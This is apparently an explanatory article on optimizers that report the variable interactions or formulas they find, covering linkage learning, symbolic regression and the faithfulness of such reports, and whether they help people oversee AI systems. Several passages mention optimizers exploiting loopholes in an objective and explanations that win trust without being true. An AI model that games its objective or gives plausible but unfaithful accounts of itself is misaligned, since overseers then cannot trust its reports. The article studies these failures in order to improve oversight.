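# Optimizers that report the structure they discover, and whether this aids oversight

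## What does it mean for an optimizer to report the structure it finds?

An optimizer is a procedure that searches a space of candidates for one that scores well. The candidates may be strings of bits, work schedules, formulas, computer programs or the weights of a neural network. The objective function, which researchers in evolutionary computation call the fitness function, gives each candidate its score. Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of candidates, vary them at random and retain the better ones. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, repeatedly adjusts one candidate in whatever direction improves its score. The solution is the candidate that the optimizer returns.

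Many optimizers treat the objective function as a black box. They submit a candidate and receive a score, but cannot see how it is computed. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this sense of "black box" from the more familiar one, a machine-learning model too complicated for people to follow. In practice, either can occur without the other. An optimizer can search a black-box function and return a one-line formula, while gradient descent uses the derivatives of its objective and usually returns a network that nobody can read.

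An optimizer that reports structure might return the groups of variables that interact, along with a solution. For example, if the objective is to maximize f = x1·x2 + x3·x4, where each variable is 0 or 1, the best string is 1111, with a score of 2. An ordinary optimizer returns only that string, which doesn't reveal how the variables interact, while a reporting optimizer also returns the groups {x1, x2} and {x3, x4}. Two variables interact when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Here, switching x1 from 0 to 1 adds a point if x2 is 1 and nothing if x2 is 0, whatever x3 and x4 are. Each pair can therefore be set without regard to the other. With fifty such pairs, knowing the groups turns a search over 2^100 strings into fifty separate searches over four combinations each.

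A method's report is the explicit structure it outputs. The pair of groups is a decomposition, a type of report that divides a problem or solution into parts and specifies how the parts interact.

### Why structure might help oversight

A high score does not prove that a solution does what its users wanted, because the solution may have earned it through a loophole in the problem's definition. *Towards Explainable Metaheuristic* (2022) warns that general-purpose search methods are good at finding such shortcuts, so users need to know whether a solution actually solves the problem. Zhou and colleagues give the same reason for wanting explanations of optimized solutions. For AI systems, this concern is part of oversight, which means people, or tools they trust, checking a system's work and behaviour well enough to catch and correct serious faults.

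Alex Flint's 2020 essay *Search versus design* gives the fullest statement of the hope that structure would help oversight. Flint contrasts two ways of engineering. In search, an engineer specifies an objective function and lets a process try many artifacts until one ranks high. In design, people build an artifact from materials they understand, alternating between construction and factorization. For example, a programmer may construct one long function that gets the job done. Once it runs, the programmer factorizes it by cutting out a piece, wrapping it, and attaching a description, such as "this code finds a local minimum of a convex function, given the function and a starting point." The programmer can then forget the inside of the piece and remember only the description.

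Flint calls such a description a "helpful story" and requires it to be both simple and accurate. A simple story is one that is convenient for a human mind, which is different from being short. For example, people reason easily about complicated social situations but struggle with rings in abstract algebra, even though a ring has a shorter definition. A story is accurate if people can treat the artifact as though it were as simple as the story without being harmed or surprised. Flint considers an artifact comprehensible when it has a helpful story and is made of comprehensible parts with only a little glue between them. By this definition, a car is comprehensible but a tree still isn't, despite centuries of botany.

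Flint describes search as construction with no factorization. The argument is that most working programs are spaghetti code, and most settings of a neural network's weights are presumably no better, so a process that rewards only the score will almost always produce something unwieldy. Even if gradient descent started at a well-organized network, the next step would probably lead away from it.

The essay's main illustration is a person who must sort lists of integers but knows no sorting algorithm, and a single wrong output will cause deaths. Training a neural network looks promising because examples are unlimited, the training signal is perfect, and the range of possible inputs is clear. Even if the network passed every test, Flint would refuse to deploy it, because infinitely many lists would remain untested and nothing would be known about how it handles longer lists or larger integers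 than those in the test set. To trust the network, Flint would look inside it, write fragments of pseudocode for larger and larger pieces, and then try to verify the pseudocode. A hand-written program would already be divided into such pieces.

One reader objected in the comments that the example relies on an artificial demand for perfection, and that a sound engineer would avoid any system in which a single sorting error is fatal. Flint conceded that the demand was unrealistic but argued that advanced AI systems would have to satisfy some conditions at every step, and that external testing could not establish that they did.

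Another comment questioned the distinction itself, since search can produce modular things too. Nobody designed biological systems, yet they divide into parts at many scales. An animal has a tube for food, bones that bear load, and muscles that pull on them. Experiments with simulated evolution suggest that the conditions matter. Circuits evolved toward one fixed goal came out tangled, while circuits evolved toward goals whose sub-goals changed every twenty generations came out modular. Flint answered that modularity is only part of what comprehension needs, since someone must still work out what each part does. The comment is a good objection to the claim that search leads to a mess by default. It is a weaker objection to the claim that search leaves out the story, which a reporting optimizer is supposed to supply. Flint wanted artifacts and stories to be produced together, but people in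 the essay's comments already disagreed about whether searching for both at once would yield stories worth trusting.

### Three kinds of report

Sometimes an optimizer searches among formulas, decision rules or programs, so the solution it finds is already explicit and serves as its own report. Zhou and colleagues note that genetic programming, which evolves programs and expressions, has long produced such symbolic solutions. Flint discusses another example, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's rule lists, which are short chains of "if" and "else if" conditions that end in a prediction.

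Other methods return a model of the problem alongside a solution that is itself opaque or trivial. *Iterated Local Search with Linkage Learning* (Tinós, Przewozniczek and colleagues, 2024) describes an optimizer that builds a graph of interacting variables as a side effect of its search. Estimation of distribution algorithms build a model as part of the search itself. They repeatedly select the better candidates from a population, fit an explicit probability model to them, and sample new candidates from the model. *A Survey of Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* (Hauschild and Pelikan, 2011) describes the resulting series of models as a "roadmap" of how the algorithm solved the problem, which practitioners can use to find dependencies between variables.

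A problem model can also include values. *Mining Potentially Explanatory Patterns via Partial Solutions* (Catalano, Brownlee and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that good solutions need not improve a user's understanding of the problem. Its method returns a catalogue of patterns such as `11**`, where a star stands for any value. It favours patterns that have many stars, occur in high-scoring candidates, and have fixed values that depend on one another, a property called atomicity. These measures give sensible results on all sixteen strings of the four-bit example. Strings that match `11**` score 1.25 on average, against 0.5 for strings in general. Strings that match `1*1*` also have a high average, 1.0, but the pattern's atomicity is negative because x1 and x3 contribute independently. The full string 1111 has the highest average but also fails on atomicity, because it only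 joins two patterns that already explain it. The method then builds new solutions by merging patterns, so the catalogue is used in both the search and the explanation.

The remaining kind is a commentary, in which the optimizer produces a solution and something else explains it to the user. In *Use of a genetic algorithm in university scheduling* (2025), the code that scores a professor's timetable also prints a sentence for each of the seven terms in the score. One such sentence says that five hours of class fall in a part of the day the professor does not prefer, so this term is 0.20. These sentences describe the score exactly, but they don't explain why the professor did not get a better timetable. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) aims to fill that gap. It combines reasoning over the problem's constraints with a language model to give contrastive explanations,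 which address why the optimizer recommended one thing and not another.

One output can mix these kinds. In a program built from named functions, the code is an explicit solution, while the names and documentation strings are commentary and may misdescribe the code, as when a function called "sort" doesn't sort.

### Faithful to the solution, faithful to the problem

A report is faithful to the solution if it correctly describes how the returned solution produces its output, and faithful to the problem if it correctly describes the function, data source or causal system under study. Research on explaining machine-learning models makes nearly the same distinction. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) named it in the title of their paper, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, and *ExplainerPFN* (2026) still treats it as a well-known tension. Camburu's definition, quoted in *Benchmarking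 Faithfulness* (2023), also separates an accurate account of a model's decision process from a correct argument for solving the task.

The four-bit function shows how a report can be faithful to the solution but false of the problem. Suppose an optimizer looks for a formula that fits recorded scores, and x2 happens to be 1 in every record. The formula x1 + x3·x4 then fits perfectly. Reporting it describes the solution exactly, since the formula is the solution, but it gives the wrong score for the string 1000, where x2 is 0.

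Chen and colleagues show the opposite failure. They trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. They divided the credit for its predictions among the features with Shapley values, a game-theory rule for sharing a joint gain. One version of the rule breaks the statistical dependence between features, and it correctly gave body mass index no credit, since the model never uses it. The version that preserves this dependence gave body mass index some credit because it correlates with features the model does use, which reflects a real pattern in the data but misdescribes the model.

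Which version is better depends on the reader's purpose, as tests by Chen and colleagues showed. For loan applicants who want to lower the risk that a lender's model assigns them, the attributions true to the model pointed to far more effective changes. In a simulated study of drug response with 40 causal genes among 1,000, the attributions true to the data recovered more of the causal genes, because the fitted model used only a few genes from correlated groups. A person overseeing an AI system is usually in the loan applicant's position, because the system will act on its own mechanism even if that mechanism doesn't match the world.

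A model can predict well even if its explanation does not describe the structure of the problem. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared feature attributions across models with equivalent predictions in 93,510 comparisons. In an experiment that held the training data fixed, models of the same family ranked features identically, while models from different families, such as trees and linear models, often disagreed. Each attribution may be right about its own model, but attributions that disagree cannot all be read as accounts of the problem.

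Faithfulness also comes in degrees. The interaction graph of Tinós and colleagues contains only real interactions, but it can omit some. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that any explanation simpler than the model it explains must lose something, so researchers should measure how faithful it is and where. They add that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also needs testing.

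### Readable and interpretable

A faithful report may still be useless to its reader. A report is readable if a person can follow its text, and interpretable if a person can use it to predict what the solution will do. Definitions of interpretability vary. Zhou and colleagues call a model interpretable when a human can follow its decisions without aids, which is closer to readable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sets a higher bar by defining interpretability as the extent to which a human can "predict, audit, or modify" a model's behaviour from its structure alone.

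*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients and predictions or only its predictions. The predictions were the same for everyone. People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were best at guessing what the model would predict. In a later analysis of the first two experiments, those who saw all eight coefficients were the worst, although they could see the complete and exact formula.

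Seeing the coefficients also made people less likely to correct the model when it badly overpriced odd apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. That effect nearly vanished once the screen pointed out the odd apartments, which suggests that the extra detail had kept people from noticing them. The participants were laypeople, and specialists might do better, but the participants also had only eight coefficients to read.

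The reverse failure is a report that is easy to follow but untrue of the solution. Flint describes an attempt by other researchers to train neural networks so that a decision tree would approximate them. On one task the tree agreed with its network on about 85–90% of test cases. It matched the network's outputs without describing its inner workings, and it was no help in the cases where the two disagreed.

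A report can help users without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. In *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation* (2025), for example, explanations of an optimizer's work schedules clearly improved people's accuracy and efficiency in an industrial setting, but it would take a different test to show whether those explanations were faithful.

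How useful reporting optimizers are for oversight depends on three questions. The first is how much speed or accuracy they give up, since searching for interactions can require extra evaluations, and allowing only formulas or short programs may exclude the best-scoring solutions. The second is how often their reports are true, and whether they are true of the solution or of the problem. The third is whether people overseeing a capable AI system could base their checks on such reports, given that even eight visible coefficients were enough to mislead.

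## How can an evolutionary optimizer learn which variables depend on each other?

A genetic algorithm is an evolutionary algorithm that makes new candidates mainly by crossover, which combines parts of two parents. Crossover works better when it passes on whole groups of interacting variables than when it splits them. The four-bit trap function, a standard test problem, illustrates the harm of splitting these groups. The string 1111 scores 4, and every other string scores 3 minus its number of ones. So 0000 scores 3, a string with a single one scores 2, and a string with three ones scores 0, even though it is only one bit away from the best string.

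Averaged over all settings of the other three bits, strings with x1 = 0 score 1.5 and strings with x1 = 1 score 1.125. The same is true of every other bit, so an algorithm that tunes the bits separately drifts towards 0000, away from the optimum.

Uniform crossover takes each bit of the child from one parent or the other at random. If the parents are 1111 and 0000, the child is 1111 about once in sixteen tries, and the average child scores about 1.3. In a problem made of ten four-bit traps, one parent might have solved the first five and the other the last five, with zeros elsewhere. Uniform crossover would then produce the complete solution with probability 2^-40, or about one in a trillion. Exchanging each group whole would produce it about once in a thousand tries.

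Dushatskiy, Virgolin and colleagues (2021) explain in *Parameterless Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithms* that this is why uniform crossover can need a population that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, while crossover that keeps each group intact needs one that grows only polynomially. If the user already knew the groups, trying all sixteen settings of each of the ten traps would take only 160 evaluations. Researchers call the interactions between variables linkage, and the search for them linkage learning.

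### Reading links from the population

Statistical linkage learning looks for variables whose values tend to occur together in good candidates. Estimation of distribution algorithms can do this by fitting a probability model to the better candidates in the population. The simplest models record only the share of ones at each position, which treats every variable as independent. These models fail on traps, and so do models limited to pairs of variables. According to Dushatskiy and colleagues, only algorithms that model larger groups solve concatenated traps with an amount of computation that grows polynomially with problem size.

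The Bayesian optimization algorithm (BOA) fits a new Bayesian network in each generation. This is a graph in which each variable has arrows coming from its parents, the variables its probability depends on. Emmendorfer and Pozo (2007), in *Effective linkage learning using low-order statistics and clustering*, write the model as the product of each variable's probability given its parents. For a trap, x4 might have arrows from x1, x2 and x3, with a table recording that x4 is usually 1 when all three are 1 and usually 0 otherwise. Finding the best network is NP-hard, so the algorithm builds the graph greedily and penalizes complexity. A later version, hierarchical BOA, saves space by storing only the combinations of values that appear in the population.

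A linkage tree is cheaper because it records only which variables belong together, without their probabilities. The algorithm starts by computing the mutual information of every pair of variables:

MI(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

Here H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable a value is. Mutual information is 0 when two variables are independent and 1 bit when two evenly split binary variables always match. A dependency structure matrix lists the mutual information for every pair of variables. The algorithm then puts each variable in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the highest average mutual information between their members, until one group remains.

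Suppose the selected population for two four-variable traps contains 00000000, 11110000, 00001111 and 11111111 in equal numbers. Two variables in the same trap have a mutual information of 1 bit, and two in different traps have 0, so when the algorithm builds the tree, it groups all the variables within each trap before it joins the two groups. To use the tree, the algorithm copies one group's values from a donor into another candidate and checks whether the score improves. Building the tree takes time proportional to nℓ² per generation, where n is the population size and ℓ the number of variables, compared with nℓ³ for hierarchical BOA.

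These methods can report false links because they measure patterns in the population, and selection can create patterns between variables that don't interact. The variables in f = x1 + x2, for example, don't interact. If the algorithm keeps the best three of the four possible strings, the population is 11, 10 and 01. Each variable is 1 in two-thirds of these strings, so if they were independent, 11 would make up four-ninths of the population. It makes up one-third, and the mutual information is about 0.25 bits rather than zero. In small populations, correlations also arise by chance, and copying a successful candidate spreads values that didn't contribute to its success.

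Statistics on pairs can also miss dependencies. If the selected strings are 000, 011, 101 and 110 in equal numbers, every pair of variables looks independent, although the values of any two determine the third.

The accuracy of the models is easiest to check on problems with a known structure. Hauschild, Pelikan and colleagues (2009), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Models in Hierarchical BOA*, examined the learned networks on four classes of test problem, including concatenated traps and random problems made of small parts, and found that the networks corresponded closely to the underlying structure. This is good evidence for problems built from small groups of strongly dependent variables, but it doesn't carry over to every domain. Andreadis, Alderliesten and Bosman (2024), in *Fitness-based Linkage Learning and Maximum-Clique Conditional Linkage Modelling for Gray-box Optimization*, note that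 mutual information has proven ineffective for continuous variables.

### Testing links by flipping bits

Empirical linkage learning changes variables and compares the scores. Take a string x and two variables, g and h. Let δg(x) be the change in score when g alone flips, and let x⊕1h be the string x with h flipped. The test measures the effect of flipping g twice, before and after flipping h:

ω = |δg(x⊕1h) − δg(x)|

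If ω is not zero, the effect of g depends on the value of h, so the two interact. The test needs four scores: for x itself, with g flipped, with h flipped, and with both flipped. For f = x1·x2 + x3, starting from 000, the results are:

| Variables flipped | Testing x1 with x2 | Testing x1 with x3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | f(000) = 0 | f(000) = 0 |
| x1 only | f(100) = 0 | f(100) = 0 |
| The other only | f(010) = 0 | f(001) = 1 |
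| Both | f(110) = 1 | f(101) = 1 |
| ω | 1 | 0 |

The test finds the link between x1 and x2. For x1 and x3, ω is 0 from every starting string, because x3 adds its point regardless of the value of x1.

Tinós and colleagues prove that a non-zero ω never gives a false link. The proof uses the Walsh decomposition, which expresses any function of bits as a sum of terms, each with its own subset of the variables. Flipping a variable in that subset reverses the term's sign, and flipping any other variable leaves the term unchanged. By definition, two variables interact if both are in the subset of at least one non-zero term.

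Written out, ω is the absolute value of

f(both flipped) − f(h flipped) − f(g flipped) + f(x).

Consider a term whose value at x is a. Its contribution depends on which of the two variables it contains:

- neither g nor h: a − a − a + a = 0
- g only: −a − a + a + a = 0
- h only: −a + a − a + a = 0
- both: a + a + a + a = 4a

Everything cancels except the terms that contain both variables. If there are no such terms, ω is 0, so a non-zero ω proves that g and h interact.

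The test can also miss a link, because the shared terms in the same sum can cancel each other at a particular string. For example, suppose f = x1·x2·x3 and the optimizer tests x1 with x2. When x3 is 0, the four strings 000, 100, 010 and 110 all score 0, so ω is 0. When x3 is 1, the string 111 scores 1 and the other three score 0, so ω is 1. An optimizer that ran this test only where x3 = 0 would never report the link between x1 and x2.

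The guarantee requires exact scores. If the objective function is noisy, four scores that should cancel may not, and the test can then report a link that doesn't exist. *Obtaining Partition Crossover masks using Statistical Linkage Learning* (Przewozniczek, Frej and colleagues, 2026) uses the statistical approach for noisy problems whose dependencies are hidden.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the strength of a link. Tinós and colleagues define strength as the average of ω over all possible strings, but their algorithm averages only over visited strings where ω was not zero. In x1·x2·x3, x1 and x2 interact only when x3 is 1, so the true strength of their link is 0.5. The algorithm would record 1, the same as for x1·x2, where they always interact.

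### The cost of the tests, and what they found

An earlier method, direct linkage empirical discovery, flips one variable, then checks whether flipping each other variable improves the score in only one of two strings, the string with and without that first flip. It never reports a false link either, but it uses evaluations solely to test for links. Comparing every pair of 1,000 variables from one starting string takes 500,501 evaluations. Later versions use fewer by testing only when there is evidence of an undiscovered link between two groups of variables.

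The two criteria also differ in what they count as a link. For example, if f = (x1 + x2)² and both variables start at 0, flipping x1 gains 1 point, or 3 if x2 has already flipped. Direct discovery finds no link because both changes are improvements, while ω is 2. The variables do interact, but this doesn't affect the solution, because each variable is always better at 1.

Tinós and colleagues avoid separate tests by reordering an ordinary local search, which flips one bit at a time and keeps improvements. The algorithm stores the score changes from flips it rejected. After it accepts a flip of a variable h, it tries the rejected flips again. In their example, flipping x5 changes the score by −0.6 before h is flipped and by −0.8 afterwards, which shows that x5 and h are linked.

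According to the paper, this needs no additional evaluations. None are made only to test links, but revisiting variables makes each local search longer. On the paper's main test problem, the median number of steps rose by 7% to 29%, depending on the settings. With equal running time, solution quality differed significantly from that of ordinary local search in only 7 of 72 comparisons, but the version that learned links did worse in all seven. Four of the seven were on the knapsack problem, where one variant's error rose from 0.39% to 0.43% with 2,000 items.

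The main test problem was NK landscapes, which are sums of random functions that each depend on a few variables. The researchers knew the true graph of each landscape, so they could count missing links. They used 100, 500 and 1,000 variables, with three or five variables in each function. After 5,000 rounds of search, the median share of true links found ranged from 90.4% to 100% across these settings. The lowest median was for problems with 1,000 variables and functions of three neighbouring variables. Each of these has about 2,000 true links, so roughly 190 were typically missing.

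But NK landscapes are an easy test. Their values are random real numbers, which almost never cancel exactly, so a single comparison of two linked variables should reveal the link. The missing links were probably between pairs that the search never compared. Functions like x1·x2·x3, where the link between any two variables disappears in half of all contexts, would be harder.

In the knapsack problem, the goal is to choose the most profitable set of items within a weight limit, and here the objective subtracts a penalty for excess weight. Any two items can interact, because there is some partial load to which either could be added alone but not both. The true graph therefore links every pair of items, so every link the method reported was real. With 500 items, it reported about 60% of the links. With 2,000 items, it reported between 9.4% and 30.5%, depending on how the search moved between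 local optima.

Even a complete graph would have been of little use here, since it would link every variable to every other. The link strengths were more informative because the strongest links generally involved heavy items, which are the most likely to trigger the penalty.

In the remaining experiments, the optimizer chose which features a nearest-neighbour model should use. On six of the eight datasets, the graph contained more than 94% of all possible links. One of these datasets, which the statisticians Friedman and Popescu designed for studying interactions, comes from a known formula with 100 inputs. Only eight inputs affect the output, and only four pairs of them interact in the formula. The search still linked between 98.6% and 100% of the 4,950 possible pairs.

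By the theorem, those links correctly describe the function that the optimizer was maximizing, which is the model's measured performance for each choice of features, not the formula behind the data. Adding one feature can change how much another helps a nearest-neighbour model, even if their effects in the formula are independent. A user interested in the data could easily read the graph as a description of the formula, which would be badly misleading. The links' strengths don't fully solve this, because the strongest links joined the inputs most correlated with the output, whether or not the formula combines them.

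Tinós and colleagues also tested whether the graph speeds up the search. When local search got stuck, their method flipped a random variable together with its most strongly linked neighbours. This gave the best average ranking on NK landscapes whose functions joined neighbouring variables. On larger landscapes with five randomly chosen variables per function, flipping fifty random bits worked better. On the knapsack problem, flipping two random bits did clearly better, with an error of 0.06% against 0.46% for 500 items. Knowing the structure helps a great deal on traps, but much less on problems where almost all variables interact or where simple moves already work.

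### Links that change from place to place, and continuous variables

A single graph may poorly describe a problem whose structure varies. Suppose a function equals x1·x2 when x4 is 1 and x1·x3 when x4 is 0. A graph with links from x1 to both x2 and x3 would be correct, but each solution uses only one of those links. *Solving Multi-Structured Problems by Introducing Linkage Kernels into GOMEA* (2022) calls such problems multi-structured. They can also arise when a user has several objectives, each with its own dependencies. The paper's method learns a separate linkage model for each solution from nearby solutions.

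*Conditional Direct Empirical Linkage Discovery for Solving Multi-Structured Problems* (Przewozniczek, Bosman and colleagues, 2025) extends the direct tests to this setting and gives a more general formal description of multi-structured problems. A conditional link is more informative than an ordinary one to a person reading the optimizer's report, because it includes the circumstances in which the dependence holds. It is also harder to establish, since the optimizer has to sample those circumstances.

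Przewozniczek, Chicano and colleagues (2026) focus on reducing computation in *Limited Perfect Monotonical Surrogates constructed using low-cost recursive linkage discovery*. Their method uses discovered links between variables to build a surrogate, a substitute that takes less computation to evaluate than the original objective function. Most surrogates only approximate the function they replace.

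For continuous variables, Andreadis and colleagues use the same four evaluations but shift each variable by a random amount. They compare the effect of shifting one variable before and after shifting the other, and treat relative differences below one in a million as zero. Checking all pairs of 320 variables takes 51,040 tests, or 204,160 evaluations. Their algorithm spreads the tests over the run and pauses them when they stop finding links. They also assume that the algorithm can recompute only the parts of the objective affected by a change, so each test takes much less computation.

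The authors tested the method on twelve artificial problems with known dependencies. It consistently found the same dependencies across 30 runs, although their relative strengths varied. The authors inspected the matrices and judged that the method had learned the problem structure. They chose matrices from before the search converged because the tests can become less accurate near the end. Optimizers using the learned structure needed only slightly more evaluations than those given the structure in advance, but the authors note that real problems often have less regular structure.

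*Loop-Extrusion Linkage* (Unlu, 2026) infers links from variables that tend to change together in successful search steps, so it needs no dedicated tests. The method arranges the variables in a line with strongly linked ones close together, then searches overlapping stretches of that line. In tests on six functions of 96 variables, it had the best median result on three after 10,000 evaluations, but simpler methods often beat it after 50,000. The learned order consistently outperformed a random one. But because the links come from correlations, they lack the guarantee that a non-zero ω provides.

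### When can an optimizer learn the decomposition?

In general, finding every dependence requires evaluating all 2^ℓ strings. *Working Principles of Model-Based Genetic Algorithms in PAC Framework* (Yu, Chang and Chen, 2025) proves that some classes of problem are much easier. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard for learning that requires an algorithm to succeed with high probability using resources that grow only polynomially.

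Under their definition, a variable u affects v if fixing u can change the best value of v when all the free variables take their best values. In the four-bit trap, the best completion is 1111 if x1 is fixed at 1 and 0000 if x1 is fixed at 0. The best value of x2 changes with x1, so there is an arrow from x1 to x2. There are no arrows in (x1 + x2)², even though ω is not zero.

The theory assumes that the problem has a unique best string. A function that awards a point whenever x1 = x2 breaks this assumption, because 00 and 11 tie. The authors suggest dividing the population into clusters that approach different optima and applying the results to each cluster. The theory also assumes no weak epistasis, which occurs when several variables together change the best value of another variable but no smaller subset of them does.

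Under these assumptions, the arrows determine the decomposition. A variable and all the variables with a chain of arrows leading to it form the smallest group containing that variable whose best values stay best whatever the remaining variables are. Given the arrows, an optimizer could solve these groups in order, using a polynomial number of evaluations as long as no set of mutually dependent variables is larger than about the logarithm of the problem size.

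When it isn't known which variables depend on which, the algorithm starts with random strings and considers small sets of variables before larger ones. For each set, it tries every setting of those variables in every string. If the same setting is best in every string, the algorithm fixes it permanently and continues with the remaining variables.

In a four-bit trap, each bit is better at 0 unless the other three are all 1, when 1 is better. The algorithm therefore needs at least one string with 111 in those three positions to avoid fixing the bit at the wrong value. One random string in eight has this pattern, so the chance that none of fifty random strings has it is about 0.1%.

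The general theorem limits how many variables can affect any one variable and how large a mutually dependent set can be. If a constant k bounds both, the algorithm finds the best string with probability 1 − δ, using a number of evaluations that grows no faster than

2^(k + k² + k³) · ℓ^(k+1) · (ln ℓ + ln(1/δ)).

This bound is polynomial in ℓ, so with limited dependence the computation required does not grow exponentially with the number of variables. However, for k = 4, the value for traps, the first factor is 2^84, or about 2 × 10^25. The bound covers the worst case and gives little indication of how much computation a practical run needs.

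Finding the best string is also easier than finding the correct decomposition. An optimizer may reach the best string without identifying the groups if misleading combinations are rare enough, so a successful solution does not prove that the optimizer has the right decomposition. To guarantee that the algorithm can decide whether a proposed group is independent of the rest, the authors also need misleading combinations to be common enough to appear in the sample.

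The paper's example of a dependence that sampling almost never reveals is a modified version of OneMax, a simple problem in which the score is the number of ones in a string. The modified version gives the all-zeros string a score of 1.5. With three variables, if x1 and x2 are both 0, then x3 = 0 scores 1.5 and x3 = 1 scores only 1, so 0 is better. If either x1 or x2 is 1, then x3 = 1 is better. Fixing only one of them at 0 leaves 1 as the best value of x3, because the other can still be 1. This dependence is weak by the paper's definition, and the paper's theorems exclude it.

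With 100 variables, the last variable is better at 0 only if the other 99 are all 0. The ω test does no better, because it can detect an interaction between two variables only when the other 98 are all 0, which happens in about one random string in 3 × 10^29. An optimizer would almost certainly report 100 independent variables, and the report would be correct for every string it had evaluated.

Yu and colleagues argue that such dependencies hardly affect evolution. They ran a simple genetic algorithm 1,000 times on five small versions of this problem joined together. The more variables a dependency involved, the less likely it was to be visible in the initial population, and its visibility fell rapidly as crossover and mutation broke up the pattern.

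The argument is sound for finding the best string in this example, because the exceptional string scores only 1.5 and the best scores 100. But the exception would be just as hard to find if it scored 1,000, and then the optimizer would return the wrong string as well as the wrong structure. If the score measured the harm a system could do, a reviewer would most need to know about that one input, and a report of 100 independent variables would not reveal it.

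## How often does symbolic regression recover the true equation?

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a table of measurements, choosing both the form of the formula and the numbers in it. Ordinary regression adjusts only the numbers in a fixed form, such as a straight line. The formula that symbolic regression returns is also its report of the problem's structure, and that report is correct only if the formula matches the equation that generated the data.

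Exact recovery means finding an expression symbolically equivalent to the true equation, not just one that fits the data. For example, x(x + 1) counts as recovering x² + x, but sin x does not count as recovering x, even though the two nearly agree when x is small.

### Searching over expression trees

Most methods store each formula as an expression tree. In the tree for 3.2 + x1, the plus sign is at the top, with the constant 3.2 and the variable x1 below it. Operators such as +, × and sin act on whatever is below them, and the user chooses which operators to allow. The size of a formula is usually its number of nodes, which is three here.

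A mutation makes a small random change to one tree, such as replacing + with ×, altering a constant, inserting a node or cutting off a branch. Crossover swaps branches between two trees. For example, crossing x·y + 2 with sin(x) − y could produce sin(x) + 2 and x·y − y.

Constants make the search harder because a formula with the right structure scores badly if its constants are wrong. If the true equation is 4.7·sin(0.3x), the candidate sin(x) may fit worse than a straight line. Many methods therefore adjust the constants numerically before deciding whether to keep a formula.

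Larger formulas can usually fit better, so many methods return a Pareto front, the set of candidates for which no other candidate is both simpler and more accurate. For data on how kinetic energy depends on mass, speed and the speed of light, *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reports a front of four formulas, including the classical mv²/2 and Einstein's longer, more accurate one.

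*Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, an open-source program that scientists have used in fields from astrophysics to economics. By default, PySR starts with 40 populations of 1,000 tiny random formulas, then repeatedly evolves, simplifies and optimizes each population.

In the evolve stage, PySR repeatedly draws 12 formulas at random and usually selects the best as a parent. It mutates a copy of the parent, which replaces the oldest formula in the population. Replacing the oldest formula rather than the worst stops one that does well early from taking over. About one step in a hundred uses crossover instead of mutation. PySR sometimes accepts a mutation that worsens the fit, especially early in the stage. It also penalizes whichever formula sizes are currently common, so the search keeps exploring both short and long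 formulas.

In the simplify stage, PySR applies rules of algebra. It does this only after many mutations, because a redundant formula can be a useful intermediate step. For example, x·x − x·x equals 0, but a single mutation can turn it into x·x − x·y. In the optimize stage, a standard numerical method adjusts the constants in every formula. PySR then records the most accurate formula of each size, copies some good formulas between populations and repeats the loop.

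### Splitting a formula into parts

AI Feynman 2.0 tries to break the problem up before searching for formulas. It first trains a neural network to reproduce the data. The network can then estimate the output for combinations of inputs that aren't in the data, so the method can run experiments on the network.

One of these experiments is a version of the four-score test for links between variables. The method predicts the output at one corner of a rectangle of input values from the outputs at the other three, assuming that the inputs don't interact. If the errors are small, it splits the function into a sum of two parts and solves each part separately. A similar test that uses multiplication instead of addition finds functions that are products of separate parts.

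Another test checks whether several inputs affect the output only through a combined quantity. In (x + 2y)·z, for example, changing z alters how strongly the output responds to x and y, but the response to y is always twice the response to x. This constant ratio shows that x and y act through one combined quantity, even before the method has identified that quantity.

The method keeps splitting until each piece is a simple polynomial or short enough to find by trying formulas in order of complexity. When it recombines the pieces, it discards any combination that is not on the Pareto front. It also tries rounding the constants, so 1.9997 might become 2.

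Udrescu and colleagues tested the method on 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*. It recovered 73 of them even after they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the outputs. In one of its failures on other equations, it correctly separated a function into a part containing only α and a part containing only β, but it couldn't find a formula for the α part, which was long and had no second variable to split off.

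These tests examine the neural network, so they can be wrong where the network fits poorly. Udrescu and colleagues argue that fitting noise would usually make a function look less separable than it is. In that case the method would miss real splits more often than it would report false ones.

### Why a good fit does not establish the form

*ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) points out that slightly noisy data cannot distinguish x² from x² + log x when x is large. At x = 100, the first is 10,000 and the second is about 10,004.6, a difference of less than 0.05%. But at x = 0.01, the first is 0.0001 and the second is about −4.6. If all the measurements come from large values of x, a search that favours short formulas will return x² whichever equation is true.

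Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, report a clear case from real data, Kepler's measurements of six planets. Kepler's third law says that a planet's orbital period P grows in proportion to a^1.5, where a is its distance from the sun. In rescaled units, one method instead found

P = 1.98·tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78.

The formula's R², the share of the variation it accounts for, rounds to 1.00. But tanh never exceeds 1, so the formula implies that no planet at any distance can have a period above 2.76 in the rescaled units. If the rescaling used the mean and spread of all six planets' periods, that limit is about 37 years. Uranus, which Kepler didn't know about, has a period of 84 years.

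The formula has four adjustable constants, and the researchers held back a quarter of the data for testing, which is only one or two planets. A near-perfect score on so few points is weak evidence that the formula has the right form.

### Recovery of secret formulas

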